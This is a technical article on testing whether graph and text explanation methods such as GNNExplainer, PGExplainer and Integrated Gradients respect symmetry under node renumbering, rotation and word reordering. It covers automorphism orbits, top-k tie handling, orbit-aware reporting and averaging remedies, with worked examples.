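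Xu and colleagues measured a related effect, the difference in scores between interchangeable parts of a molecule, which should be scored equally. The average asymmetry was between 0.14 and 0.17 for GNNExplainer and about 0.000000002 for gradient methods. They explain that even if the loss treats two parts alike, an optimiser that favours small explanations need not give them equal weights.

### PGExplainer and the order of the endpoints

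PGExplainer trains one small neural network on many graphs and then uses it to score the edges of any graph. For each edge, the network takes as input the states of the two endpoints, joined into one list. In an undirected edge, neither endpoint naturally comes first. *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* (Luong, Da Silva and colleagues, 2023) points out that PGExplainer joins the states in the order of the node numbers. The paper adds that most explainers that score undirected edges have a similar problem, and that shuffling the nodes could change their performance drastically.

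With the path's node values as states, a trained network could double the first state, subtract the second, and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The edge 3–4 has the states (3, 1), so z = 5 and its score is 0.99. After the renumbering, the same edge is 1–4 and the network receives its states as (1, 3), so z = −1 and its score is 0.27. The other two edges keep their order and their scores of 0.50 and 0.73. The most important edge has therefore become the least important, although the cosine similarity between the scores before and after renumbering is still 0.85.

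In practice, the size of the effect depends on how differently the trained network treats its two inputs. If the training files always list carbon atoms before hydrogen atoms, for example, the network may learn to depend on that order, and a random numbering will often break it.

Luong and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method by comparing the two states entry by entry and listing the larger values first, then the smaller ones. For the edge in the example, this gives (3, 1) in both numberings. However, this ordering loses some information when states have several entries. The states (1, 4) and (3, 2) give larger values (3, 4) and smaller values (1, 2), and so do the states (3, 4) and (1, 2). Adding the network's scores for the two possible orders of the states also makes the result independent of the numbering, without mixing entries from the two states.

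The software can have the same effect without changing the network. Many graph libraries store an undirected edge twice, once in each direction. If the explainer always puts the sending node first, it scores both (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the total is 1.26 in either numbering.

This may be why Xu and colleagues found almost no asymmetry in a current implementation of PGExplainer. The asymmetry averaged exactly 0 on one set of molecules and 8.2 × 10⁻²⁸ on a set of proteins. The protein result is weak evidence. Neighbouring float32 numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so two scores can differ by as little as 10⁻²⁸ only if both are almost zero. An explainer that gave every edge a score of almost zero would look just as symmetric. Since implementations differ, the tester should check the version that users will run.

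### Is it noise or the numbering?

The rerun control is particularly important for graph explainers because their output can vary a lot between runs. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kosan and colleagues in which the Jaccard similarity between runs was close to 0.5. Two sets of ten edges with that similarity share about seven. Without this control, a tester who found a similarity of 0.5 after renumbering could wrongly conclude that the method depends on the numbering.

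The table shows the results of the control for the two-bond example and for the edge network on the path. The results are averages over all permutations, assuming that GNNExplainer draws each starting weight independently from the same distribution.

| Method and setting | Rerun control | Score after renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, new seed for every run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GNNExplainer, fixed seed, edge list keeps its order | 1 | 1 |
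| GNNExplainer, fixed seed, library sorts the edges | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edge network, lower-numbered endpoint first | 1 | 0.89 |
| Edge network, larger values first | 1 | 1 |

With new seeds, the two scores are equal, so the random start accounts for all the disagreement. With a fixed seed, GNNExplainer assigns starting weights by position in the edge list. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the order of that list, so the method picks the same bond every time and appears perfect. Sorting the list after renumbering swaps the two bonds' starting weights half the time, and the score falls to 0.5. If users will run the software with a fixed seed, the tester should therefore shuffle the edge list as well as the node numbers.

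The edge network has no random step after training, so its rerun control is 1 and the whole drop to 0.89 comes from the endpoint order. The tester has to keep the trained network fixed during this comparison, because retraining it for every explanation would mix the effect of the numbering with the randomness of training.

Testing an optimising method takes a lot of computation. With 50 renumberings per molecule and a fresh reference run for each renumbering, 433 molecules require 43,300 explanations. Xu and colleagues used 100 to 150 optimisation steps per explanation for GNNExplainer, so the test would take at least 4.3 million steps. The tester can get the rerun control by comparing the reference runs with one another, which requires no further explanations.

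### Errors in the test code

Using a fresh copy of the model for each method avoids the edge masks that GNNExplainer leaves behind. Xu and colleagues found that these masks silently disable the path along which gradient methods differentiate, so a method that runs later can fail because of the masks rather than a flaw in the method. The masks can also change the model's output. If the weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 remain on the three edges of the path graph, the output is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 6 + 0.5 · 3 = 3.9 instead of 11.

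The usual model check may miss this error. As long as the edge list keeps its order, the output is 3.9 before and after renumbering, so the altered model looks invariant. If the library sorts the edges, the output changes to 5.9. The tester should therefore compare the model's output with a value recorded before any explainer ran.

Edge directions cause a different error. Suppose an explainer gives the direction 3→4 a score of 0.9 and 4→3 a score of 0.1. To get one score per edge, some code keeps only the direction from the lower-numbered node to the higher-numbered one, so the edge gets 0.9. After the renumbering, the code keeps 1→4, which was 4→3, so the same edge gets 0.1. Xu and colleagues add the two scores, which gives 1.0 in both numberings.

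Adding the scores for the two directions can also hide a disagreement, since a second run with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would have the same total. If users see the directions separately, the tester should compare them separately.

If a library sorts the edge list after renumbering, the tester can match edges by their endpoints, unless two nodes share more than one edge. The tester can then give each edge an ID and carry it through the renumbering, as long as the model does not receive the ID as a feature. Edge attributes must also move with their edges, because a library that sorts the endpoints but not the bond types creates a different molecule.

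The tester should use the stored permutation to match nodes before and after renumbering, as with repeated words. In a symmetric graph, matching atoms by element and neighbours can pair an atom with a different one in an equivalent position.

### Networks that respect rotation

Some graph networks also receive the position of each atom in space. A molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, so developers build networks whose internal states rotate with it and whose energy prediction stays the same. An explanation that gives each atom one score should then be invariant to rotation and equivariant to renumbering.

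*On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EquiGX, a method for explaining such networks. It divides the prediction into relevance scores and passes them back through the layers to the input, using rules adapted to the networks' geometric operations. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, EquiGX identified important geometric structures and outperformed the alternatives. But as Xu and colleagues note, Ling and colleagues did not establish that the explanations themselves are equivariant. Good results on molecules in fixed positions would not establish this, because the scores could still change when a molecule is rotated.

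A test would rotate the coordinates and compare each atom's total score, because the scores for separate coordinates can change under rotation. In the earlier Integrated Gradients example with f(x) = x₁² + x₂², a quarter turn changed the two coordinate scores from (1, 4) to (4, 1), but their sum remained 5. More generally, an atom's total score under Integrated Gradients is the dot product of its position and an average gradient. Rotating both leaves the dot product unchanged, so the total passes the test.

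The test should also shift the whole molecule, since the output of these networks usually doesn't depend on its location either. For two atoms on a line with f = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of −2 and 6 when the atoms are at 1 and 3. Moving both atoms one unit to the right leaves f at 4 but changes the scores to −4 and 8. Placing the centre of the molecule at zero before each explanation removes the dependence on location, and both atoms then get a score of 2.

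Crabbé and van der Schaar define their scores only for finite groups, and there are infinitely many rotations. A tester can still draw rotations uniformly at random and average the similarities. Shifts can't be drawn uniformly, because a molecule can move any distance, so the tester has to choose a range and report it with the score.

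## Symmetric graphs and the choice of the top-k edges

Renumbering a graph's nodes usually changes the arrays that store it, but some renumberings leave every array unchanged. A renumbering that maps a graph, with its node features, exactly onto itself is called an automorphism. For example, suppose all four nodes of the path a–b–c–d have the same features. Reversing the path swaps a with d and b with c, but the same pairs of positions are still connected and the features are still equal. The path's only automorphisms are this reversal and the identity, which moves nothing.

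An orbit is a set of nodes or edges that automorphisms map onto one another. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) describes the members of an orbit as structurally identical. The reversal swaps the edges ab and cd, so they form one orbit, and it maps bc onto itself, so bc forms its own orbit.

### Why equivariance forces ties

Suppose g is an automorphism of the graph x. Then ρ[g]x = x, so equivariance requires

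e(x) = ρ′[g]e(x).

All edges in an orbit must therefore have the same score, just as the copies of a repeated word must in a bag-of-words model. The general form of this result, known as Curie's principle, is that an equivariant map never decreases the symmetry of its input. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) states the theorem and credits it to Kaba and Ravanbakhsh.

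The tie is correct, because the model cannot distinguish ab from cd. But users often see a top-k report, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features of an explanation. If there is room for only one of the two edges, the report has to omit the other, even though their scores are equal.

Two small models show when this happens. The coverage model counts the nodes that have at least one neighbour, so its output for the path is 4. Deleting ab isolates node a and lowers the output to 3, and deleting cd does the same to node d. Deleting bc isolates no node, so the output stays at 4. The scores of ab, bc and cd are therefore (1, 0, 1). A top-1 report must leave out either ab or cd, but a top-2 report can show both.

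The degree model multiplies the numbers of neighbours at the two ends of each edge and sums the products. For the path, the output is 1·2 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 8. Without ab, three nodes remain connected and the output is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Without bc, two separate edges remain and the output is 2. The drops in output give ab, bc and cd scores of 4, 6 and 4. A top-1 report can therefore show bc alone, but a top-2 report must also include either ab or cd, which have equal scores.

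If the model makes a prediction for one node, only automorphisms that keep that node in place force ties between edge scores. The reversal moves a to d, so it doesn't restrict the explanation of the prediction for a. With one message-passing layer, that prediction can depend on ab but not on cd, so the two edges should usually have different scores.

### The impossibility result

In a preprint of July 2026, Xu and colleagues ask when a rule can pick one explanation and still respect symmetry, that is, be equivariant. They call a set of edges valid if it passes a test based on the model's outputs, such as keeping the predicted class. A valid set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is valid.

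They prove that a rule can return a single, minimal explanation of a graph that respects its symmetries if and only if some minimal valid explanation stays the same under every automorphism of the graph.

For the "only if" part, let Φ be a rule with all three properties and σ an automorphism of the graph G. Respecting symmetry means Φ(σG) = σΦ(G). Since σG = G, this gives Φ(G) = σΦ(G). Since σ was arbitrary, Φ(G) is a minimal valid explanation that every automorphism of G leaves unchanged.

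For the "if" part, let E be a minimal valid explanation that every automorphism of G leaves unchanged. The rule can return E for G, and the renumbered E for any renumbered copy of G. If two renumberings give the same copy, they differ only by an automorphism, which doesn't change E, so the rule returns exactly one explanation for each copy.

The condition can fail for the degree model. Suppose the model predicts "positive" when its output is at least 3, and an explanation is valid if its edges alone preserve that prediction. A single edge gives an output of 1, {ab, bc} and {bc, cd} each give 4, and {ab, cd} gives 2. The minimal valid explanations are therefore {ab, bc} and {bc, cd}. The reversal swaps them, so no rule can choose one without breaking the symmetry. If the threshold were 2, {ab, cd} would also be valid, and a rule could return it.

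When the condition fails, we can give up minimality and report all three edges. In general, this means taking the union of an explanation and all its images under the graph's automorphisms. The union is valid if adding edges to a valid explanation never makes it invalid, but this does not hold for every test of validity.

We can also report both pairs as alternatives. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) recommends this approach for equivariant networks in general. The network outputs a set of possible answers, and the whole set transforms with the input. Choosing a pair at random with equal probabilities is also equivariant on average, but each run shows only one pair. Xu and colleagues note that current measures of fidelity, sparsity and agreement with a known answer all take a single set of edges, so reporting alternatives would require new measures.

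Their contribution is to apply group theory to the reports that graph explainers produce and to measure how often the problem occurs. They do not claim that the group theory itself is new.

### The subset-sum test

A set of edges stays the same under every automorphism exactly when it consists of whole orbits. If a set stays the same and contains one edge of an orbit, it must contain the whole orbit, because each of the other edges can be reached from that edge by an automorphism. Conversely, automorphisms move edges only within their orbits, so they cannot change a set of whole orbits. Xu and colleagues checked this argument in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

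It leads to a test of whether a report of exactly k edges can respect the symmetry, given an attribution whose scores are equal within each orbit:

1. Find the k-th highest score, t.
2. Count the edges that score above t. Any top-k report must include all of them.
3. Subtract that count from k to get the number of places left.
4. List the sizes of the orbits whose edges score exactly t.
5. Check whether some of those sizes add up to the number of places left. If they do, the report can consist of whole orbits. If not, every top-k report of that size splits an orbit.

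The table shows the test applied to the path. It also includes a third model, which outputs the number of edges, so all three edges score 1.

| Model and budget | Edges above t | Places left | Sizes of orbits at t | Can the report avoid splitting an orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Coverage, k = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Degree, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Degree, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
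| Edge count, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | Yes |

In the last row, bc would be a symmetric answer, but software that sorts tied edges by their position in the list may return ab, which splits an orbit. The software causes this split, since bc scores equally high and would have avoided it. Xu and colleagues looked for such cases on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, among 165 combinations of molecule and k where the reported edges split an orbit. They found none where a different choice at the same k would have avoided the split.

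Their example of a symmetric molecule is 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with nitro groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) at opposite ends. Without its hydrogen atoms, it has 12 bonds. If the model ignores bond types, we can sort them into four orbits:

- the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds
- the two carbon–nitrogen bonds
- the four ring bonds next to a nitro group
- the other two ring bonds

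All four orbit sizes are even, so a report with an odd number of bonds always splits an orbit, and one with an even number may too. If the nitrogen–oxygen bonds score lowest, for example, a top-10 report has room for only two of the four, and both will come from the same nitro group if the list stores that group's bonds first. If the nitrogen–oxygen bonds score highest, followed by the two carbon–nitrogen bonds and the four ring bonds next to the nitro groups, a top-10 report contains exactly these three orbits and splits none.

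### How common the problem is

Almost all large random graphs have no automorphism other than the identity. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh treat symmetric inputs as negligible, which is reasonable for continuous data, since randomly placed points almost never form an exactly symmetric pattern. But symmetric inputs are not negligible among molecular graphs. For example, exchanging two hydrogen atoms bonded to the same carbon atom is an automorphism.

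Xu and colleagues counted the graphs with at least one automorphism, besides the identity, that is relevant to the explained prediction.

| Dataset | Type | Graphs with a relevant symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (4,337 graphs) | Molecules | 93.4% |
| MUTAG (188) | Molecules | 100% |
| BBBP (250) | Molecules | 70.0% |
| PROTEINS (250) | Proteins | 88.4% |
| Tree-Grid | Artificial | 44.0% |
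| Tree-Cycles | Artificial | 38.7% |

The first two datasets are easy to confuse because *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) uses the name MUTAG for a dataset of 4,337 molecules that Xu and colleagues identify as Mutagenicity.

A symmetric graph is a problem only if the top-k cutoff falls inside an orbit. Xu and colleagues calculated from orbit sizes and scores that this happens for 39.8% of budgets from 1 to 20 on MUTAG, 22.3% on BBBP and 19.5% on PROTEINS. Budgets in this range are realistic, since Ying and colleagues set a size limit of 10 for real data, and *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, shows the top 10 edges of each molecule.

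Some artificial benchmarks hide the problem. In one from Ying and colleagues, the pattern to find is a five-node "house", a square with a roof, whose left and right sides are interchangeable. The code attaches each house to the rest of the graph by a node on one side, which destroys the symmetry. Xu and colleagues found no symmetric cases in this benchmark, but attaching the house by the tip of its roof restored the symmetry.

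The orbit test was validated against the model itself. For each combination of graph, explanation method and k, the check applied the automorphisms to the reported edges and ran the model on both the original and the transformed set. With a relative tolerance, the orbit test agreed with this check in all 21,298 cases, which included three kinds of graph network. With an absolute tolerance, it agreed in 99.83% of the first 14,530 cases, and the exceptions differed only by rounding. An appendix table still lists agreement of 99.4% to 99.8% for proteins, probably because it uses the absolute tolerance.

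The perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because message passing guarantees that the model gives the same output for an edge set and its image under an automorphism. Any disagreement would have pointed to rounding or a programming error. Xu and colleagues call the comparison a consistency check. It did require correct automorphisms, so on BBBP they had to compare the atoms' complete feature vectors. Identifying each atom by only its largest feature would have produced false symmetries.

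### Molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups

In 25 MUTAG molecules, an automorphism swaps two nitro groups. Xu and colleagues explained a three-layer network's prediction for each molecule and counted how often the explanation included exactly one of the two groups.

| Method | Ratio of the groups' total scores | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
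| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.67 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

At k = 10, Integrated Gradients reported only one of the two groups in 6 of the 25 molecules (24%). The 95% interval is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%, because there were so few molecules. The small counts at k = 3 are not reassuring, because most reports of that size contained neither group. Whenever a report contained only one group, the model's outputs for that report and its mirror image were equal within tolerance.

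GNNExplainer has the same count at k = 10 for a different reason. Integrated Gradients scores the two groups equally, so the omission happens when the software cuts the list. GNNExplainer's optimiser can give the groups different scores, so the preference can also appear in the full attribution. In the most extreme molecule, the groups scored 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit. A reader of that attribution would conclude that one group mattered 2.93 times as much as the other.

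The choice of top-k edges can also affect comparisons between explainers. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* lists identifying both nitro groups in a molecule as a strength of PGExplainer. If the top-k cut splits an orbit, an explainer could miss one group only because of the order of the edge list. Xu and colleagues do not claim that any published result is wrong for this reason, since their models and training differ from those in earlier papers.

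They tested only networks with at most three layers and graphs with a few dozen nodes, and they trained each model with one random seed. The theorem also applies to larger networks with the same symmetry, but the measured rates may not.

### Symmetry that comes from missing information

An automorphism only has to preserve the model's input. If a network ignores bond types, swapping a single bond and a double bond may be an automorphism of its input even though the stored molecule changes.

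In the usual drawing of a nitro group, the nitrogen atom has a double bond to one oxygen atom and a single bond to the other. A network that receives only elements and connections cannot distinguish the two oxygen atoms. With only this information, the graph of 1,4-dinitrobenzene has 16 automorphisms, because each nitro group's oxygen atoms can be exchanged independently. If automorphisms must also preserve bond types, only four remain, and the orbit of four nitrogen–oxygen bonds splits into two orbits of two.

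Xu and colleagues found pairs of this kind in every MUTAG molecule. On average, ignoring bond types multiplied the number of automorphisms by 3.32, and 16.2% of a molecule's edges were in an orbit that the bond types would have split. An equivariant explanation of a network that ignores bond types has to give the same score to all edges in such an orbit, even if a chemist considers them very different.

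To test whether the missing information was responsible, they trained GINE, a graph network that takes bond features as input, and compared it with a control with the same architecture that received a constant in place of every bond feature. The table shows the share of MUTAG atom pairs that each network could separate.

| Atom pairs | Network without bond input | GINE with constant bond features | GINE with real bond features |
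|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable only if bond types are ignored (360 pairs) | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Interchangeable even with bond types (371 pairs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control rules out the architecture as the explanation, since GINE separated the pairs only when it received real bond types. Even with real bond types, however, GINE separated only 13.9% of the corresponding pairs on Mutagenicity. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which 82.8% of bonds have the same type, so bond types are less useful to the network.

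The nitro example also may not show a loss of chemical information. In a real nitro group, the electrons are shared between the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, so the bonds are equivalent and differ only in the drawing. A network that separates the two oxygen atoms has learned a drawing convention. In a carboxylic acid, however, only one of the two oxygen atoms carries a hydrogen atom. If the dataset leaves out hydrogen atoms, the bond types may be the only way to tell the oxygen atoms apart, and a network that ignores bond types loses a real distinction.

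Attributions can differ even when all node states are equal. Suppose a graph consists of a separate triangle and square, and all nodes start at 1. In each of four layers, every node sums its neighbours' states to get its new state. Every node has two neighbours, so all states double in each layer and end at 16, although no automorphism maps the triangle onto the square. The pooled output is 7 · 16 = 112. Deleting an edge of the triangle lowers it by 36, and deleting an edge of the square lowers it by 38, because the remaining paths have different lengths.

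Xu and colleagues found 325 node pairs in MUTAG with equal states but no automorphism between them. Gradient saliency gave the two nodes equal scores in 57.9% of these pairs, and Integrated Gradients did so in 20.0%. Both methods gave equal scores in all pairs that an automorphism exchanges.

### How a stability score can reward an arbitrary choice

Researchers often measure an explainer's stability by the similarity between reruns. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared ten-edge reports from three random seeds. GNNExplainer's Jaccard similarity was 0.46 to 0.47 on Mutagenicity, 0.80 on a set of molecules from AIDS research, and 0.18 to 0.19 on a set of social networks.

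A low score shows that the report depends on the seed, but a high score doesn't show that the report is the only reasonable one. The degree model has scores of (4, 6, 4), so a top-2 report contains bc and one of the outer edges. Compare three ways of handling the tie:

- Always choosing the edge that comes first in the list gives {ab, bc} every time, so the stability score is 1.
- Choosing at random gives the same report half the time. Otherwise, the two reports share one of three edges, so the average score is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = 0.67.
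- Showing both outer edges gives all three edges every time, so the score is 1.

Choosing among tied edges by list order hides the tie and gives a perfect score, while choosing at random reveals the tie and lowers the score by a third. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on real graphs, where list order and showing whole orbits both scored 1.0000 and random choice scored 0.8005.

Ties can produce a meaningless perfect score, and so can a method that ignores the network. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of which node features graph networks rely on, compares its method with a rule that selects features by their frequency. The rule doesn't use the network, so its stability across differently trained networks is always 1.

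List order is also not a fully dependable way to break ties, even with a fixed seed. According to their documentation, PyTorch's *torch.topk* can return different positions for tied elements from one call to the next, and NVIDIA's *Top-K* has a mode that may return any valid subset of the elements tied at the cut. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the edge list without changing the graph, up to 10.6% of an equivariant method's reports changed on symmetric graphs, and none changed on asymmetric graphs. A stability test can therefore detect these ties by shuffling the edge list between runs.

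However, ties explain very little of GNNExplainer's instability. Xu and colleagues found that when two runs gave different reports, an automorphism turned one report into the other in only 0.4% of cases. Kosan and colleagues attribute the instability to the shape of the loss function, which had the same effect in the two-bond example, and conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist.

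### Reporting whole orbits

Keeping every edge whose score exceeds a threshold avoids splitting orbits, since exactly tied edges are either all kept or all dropped. But a threshold doesn't let the user directly set how many edges are reported, and rounding can separate scores that should be tied if they lie very close to it. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation* offers this method as a "hard" threshold, alongside a top-k option that calls PyTorch's top-k function and can split ties. The top-k option also counts stored entries, so if the software stores each bond in both directions, k = 10 may cover only five bonds.

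Xu and colleagues propose orbit-aware reporting, which starts from a budget of k edges:

1. Add the scores of each edge's two directions, if the software stores them separately.
2. Compute the graph's automorphisms, counting nodes as interchangeable only if their complete feature vectors match. For a prediction about one node, keep only the automorphisms that leave that node in place.
3. Group the edges into orbits.
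4. Average the scores within each orbit, and sort the orbits from the highest average to the lowest.
5. Add whole orbits to the report until it contains at least k edges.
6. State the number of orbits and the size of the largest one, so that the reader knows about the symmetry.

For the second step, they use the program nauty, which McKay and Piperno (2013) describe in detail in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*. Nauty first colours the nodes by their features, then separates nodes of the same colour if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. On the path, this separates the end nodes from the middle ones. The program then gives one end node, say a, its own colour. This also separates b from c, because only b is next to a, so every node now has its own colour. Giving d its own colour instead produces the same coloured path in reverse, and matching nodes by colour across the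 two versions reveals the automorphism.

No known algorithm handles every graph in polynomial time, but molecules are easy cases. Xu and colleagues report a median time of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule and a maximum of 0.89.

With the degree model and k = 2, orbit-aware reporting starts with bc, then adds both ab and cd, for a total of three edges. On MUTAG, orbit-aware reports contained an average of 0.43 more edges than requested, and the share of reports that split an orbit fell from 83.8% to zero. The paper also gives 43.2% as the share of split reports on MUTAG, so the two figures must cover different budgets or explainers. Deleting the edges in orbit-aware reports lowered the predicted class's logit by 5.1425 on average, compared with 5.1312 for ordinary reports. This small difference is not evidence of better explanations, because slightly more edges were deleted.

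The method may return more than k edges, and its explanations are not always minimal. The average increase is 0.43 edges, but it can be much larger for individual graphs. For example, all six ring bonds of benzene form one orbit, so a request for one bond returns six. A user who can show only one edge can label it as a representative and state how many others are interchangeable with it.

Reporting whole orbits still leaves an arbitrary choice when different orbits have the same average score. In the edge-count model, {ab, cd} and {bc} both average 1, so a request for one edge returns two edges or one, depending on which orbit the software lists first. The graph's automorphisms leave both reports unchanged, but renumbering the nodes could change which one the user sees. Xu and colleagues found equal scores in different orbits in 25 MUTAG molecules. Treating all orbits with the same average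 as one block would remove this dependence but would make the report longer.

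## Repairing an explanation that fails

Orbit-aware reporting repairs a top-k report when the underlying scores are sound. If the scores themselves fail the test, the tester has to change how the method computes them. The remedies range from changing one setting, which adds no computation, to averaging many explanations, which can multiply the computation by 50 or more.

### Remedies in order of cost

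The baseline is the first thing to change. In the "not good film" example, replacing the stored text "good film film" with "film film film" requires no extra model calls. Shuffling baselines drawn from real reviews also requires no extra calls, but the scores stay noisy.

Concept detectors and methods that look for similar training examples have no baseline, but the tester can apply them to an invariant layer. For a concept detector, this only requires retraining a small classifier, but using the invariant layer can lose information. In the additive review model, that layer holds the sum of the word weights. The sum is 1 both for "dull but charming" and for a review whose only word has a weight of +1, so no classifier on this layer can distinguish the review that contains strong praise from the one that doesn't.

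The next option is to switch to a method with a guarantee, such as Integrated Gradients instead of GradientSHAP, or influence functions instead of representation similarity. The new method may measure something slightly different, and it may be slower. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that influence functions and TracIn took so much computation that they scored only 100 training examples.

Crabbé and van der Schaar would average an explanation over transformations only when no method that is invariant by design is available. They think averaging makes sense for concept detectors, because neither activation vectors nor activation regions are invariant on their own.

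### Averaging when the explanation should stay the same

For an explanation that should be invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar take the mean over all transformed versions of the input:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g e(ρ[g]x).

This is invariant because replacing x with ρ[h]x, for any h in the group, only reorders the terms of the sum. Each term becomes e(ρ[g]ρ[h]x) = e(ρ[g∘h]x). As g runs through the group, g∘h also takes every value in the group exactly once, because composing with the inverse of h recovers g. Therefore e_inv(ρ[h]x) = e_inv(x).

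For a concept detector that reports 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", the average is the share of transformed inputs in which it finds the concept. The faulty detector reports praise whenever the first word has a positive weight. "Charming" comes first in two of the six orders of "dull but charming", so the average is ⅓ for every order. If the software rounds this to the nearest whole number, the repaired detector reports that praise is absent in every order, which is consistent but misses the word "charming".

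Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this average on concept detectors for heartbeat recordings, which have 187 possible time shifts, and pictures of clothes, which have 100. For each input, they sampled shifts without replacement, averaged the detector's results and computed the invariance score. The score rose steadily with the number of shifts and reached 1 when the sample included the whole group, as the proof guarantees. The more informative result is that activation regions improved faster than activation vectors. Crabbé and van der Schaar advise adding samples only until the score is high enough. Both groups are small enough to enumerate, so the experiment doesn't show how many samples a long review or a molecule would need.

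### Averaging when the scores should move

An attribution needs a different average, because its entries refer to places in the input. The software has to undo each transformation before averaging:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ′[g]⁻¹e(ρ[g]x).

When g reorders tokens, ρ′[g]⁻¹ returns each score to its word's original position. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) defines both averages for functions in general, under the name Reynolds operators.

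The proof follows the same lines. Applying the average to ρ[h]x gives

e_eq(ρ[h]x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ′[g]⁻¹e(ρ[g∘h]x).

Write k for g∘h. Then g = k∘h⁻¹, so ρ′[g]⁻¹ = ρ′[h]ρ′[k]⁻¹. Since k also runs through the whole group, we can take ρ′[h] out of the sum:

e_eq(ρ[h]x) = ρ′[h] · (1/|G|) Σ_k ρ′[k]⁻¹e(ρ[k]x) = ρ′[h]e_eq(x).

This is the definition of equivariance. The table applies both averages to "not good film" with the stored baseline "good film film".

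| Word order | Scores by position | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good film | (−3, −1, 0) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| not film good | (−3, 0, −1) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| good not film | (0, −2, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| good film not | (0, 0, −2) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| film not good | (+1, −2, −1) | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| film good not | (+1, −1, −2) | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | (−⅔, −1, −1) | −7/3 | −⅔ | +⅓ |

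The first average gives (−⅔, −1, −1) by position whatever the word order, so it gives no information about any particular word. It would also make a correct method useless, because deletion's scores of −2, −1 and 0 would become −1 in every position. Plain cosine similarity doesn't detect the problem, since it gives the first average an equivariance score of 0.97, higher than the unrepaired method's 0.95. Subtracting the mean before comparing lowers the average's score to 0.

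The second average gives −7/3 to "not", −⅔ to "good" and +⅓ to "film" in every order, so it is exactly equivariant. But it still gives credit to "film", which has no effect on the model's output. The average is equivalent to weighting the baseline "good good good" by ⅓ and "film film film" by ⅔, and the credit for "film" comes from the first baseline. Averaging removes the effect of where "good" stood in the stored text, but each word is still partly compared with "good".

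*Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) shows that averaging a model's predictions in this way cannot increase its expected squared error if the correct answer is equivariant and all transformed versions of an input are equally likely. The same argument applies to explanations. If we take deletion's scores as correct, the unrepaired scores have a squared error of 1 in each of the six orders. After averaging, the errors are −⅓, +⅓ and +⅓, so the squared error falls to ⅓. This remaining error is the same for every word order, so more averaging over orders cannot reduce it.

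### Faults that averaging hides

Averaging can turn a programming error into a consistent wrong answer. The padding fault, for example, gives each word the score of the word after it. If we score all six word orders, undo each reordering and average the results, we get −⅓ for "not", −⅔ for "good" and −1 for "film". The equivariance score rises from 0.24 to 1, but the ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking from deletion. The tester should therefore find the cause of a failure before averaging.

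Averaging can also combine explanations that make sense only separately. In the two-bond example, GNNExplainer returns either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with a loss of 0.3. Their average, (½, ½), has a loss of 0.55, which is worse than both by the method's own criterion. The average also suggests that each bond contributes half of the prediction, when either one alone is enough. Showing the two results as alternatives is more accurate.

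If the rerun control shows that random noise explains the whole failure, there is no need to transform the input. Averaging several runs of the method on the original input reduces the noise just as much, and the simpler code leaves less room for bugs.

### Model calls and sampling error

When a group is too large to average over in full, its transformations must be sampled. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025), which applies the average to trained models, approximates it with n random transformations. A sampled average is only approximately equivariant, and sampling makes a deterministic method random.

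In the three-word example, each word's score has a standard deviation of 0.47 over the six orders. Averaging over n random orders divides this by √n, reducing it to 0.15 for 10 orders and 0.07 for 50. Two independent averages of 10 orders have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.993, but the small scores are much less certain than this suggests. Even with 50 orders, the standard deviation for "film" is a fifth of its score of ⅓.

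Averaging ablation scores over 50 reorderings of a 128-token review takes 6,450 model calls instead of 129. Testing the repaired method on another 50 reorderings of each of 500 reviews takes about 164 million calls, compared with 3.3 million for the original method.

Averaging over a small subset of the group sometimes gives exactly the same result as averaging over the whole group. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* calls such a subset a Reynolds design. For ablation with a stored baseline on a bag-of-words model, reordering the tokens changes a token's score only through that token's own position. The 128 cyclic shifts put every token in every position once, so averaging over them gives the same result as averaging over all 4 × 10²¹⁵ orders and takes 16,512 model calls.

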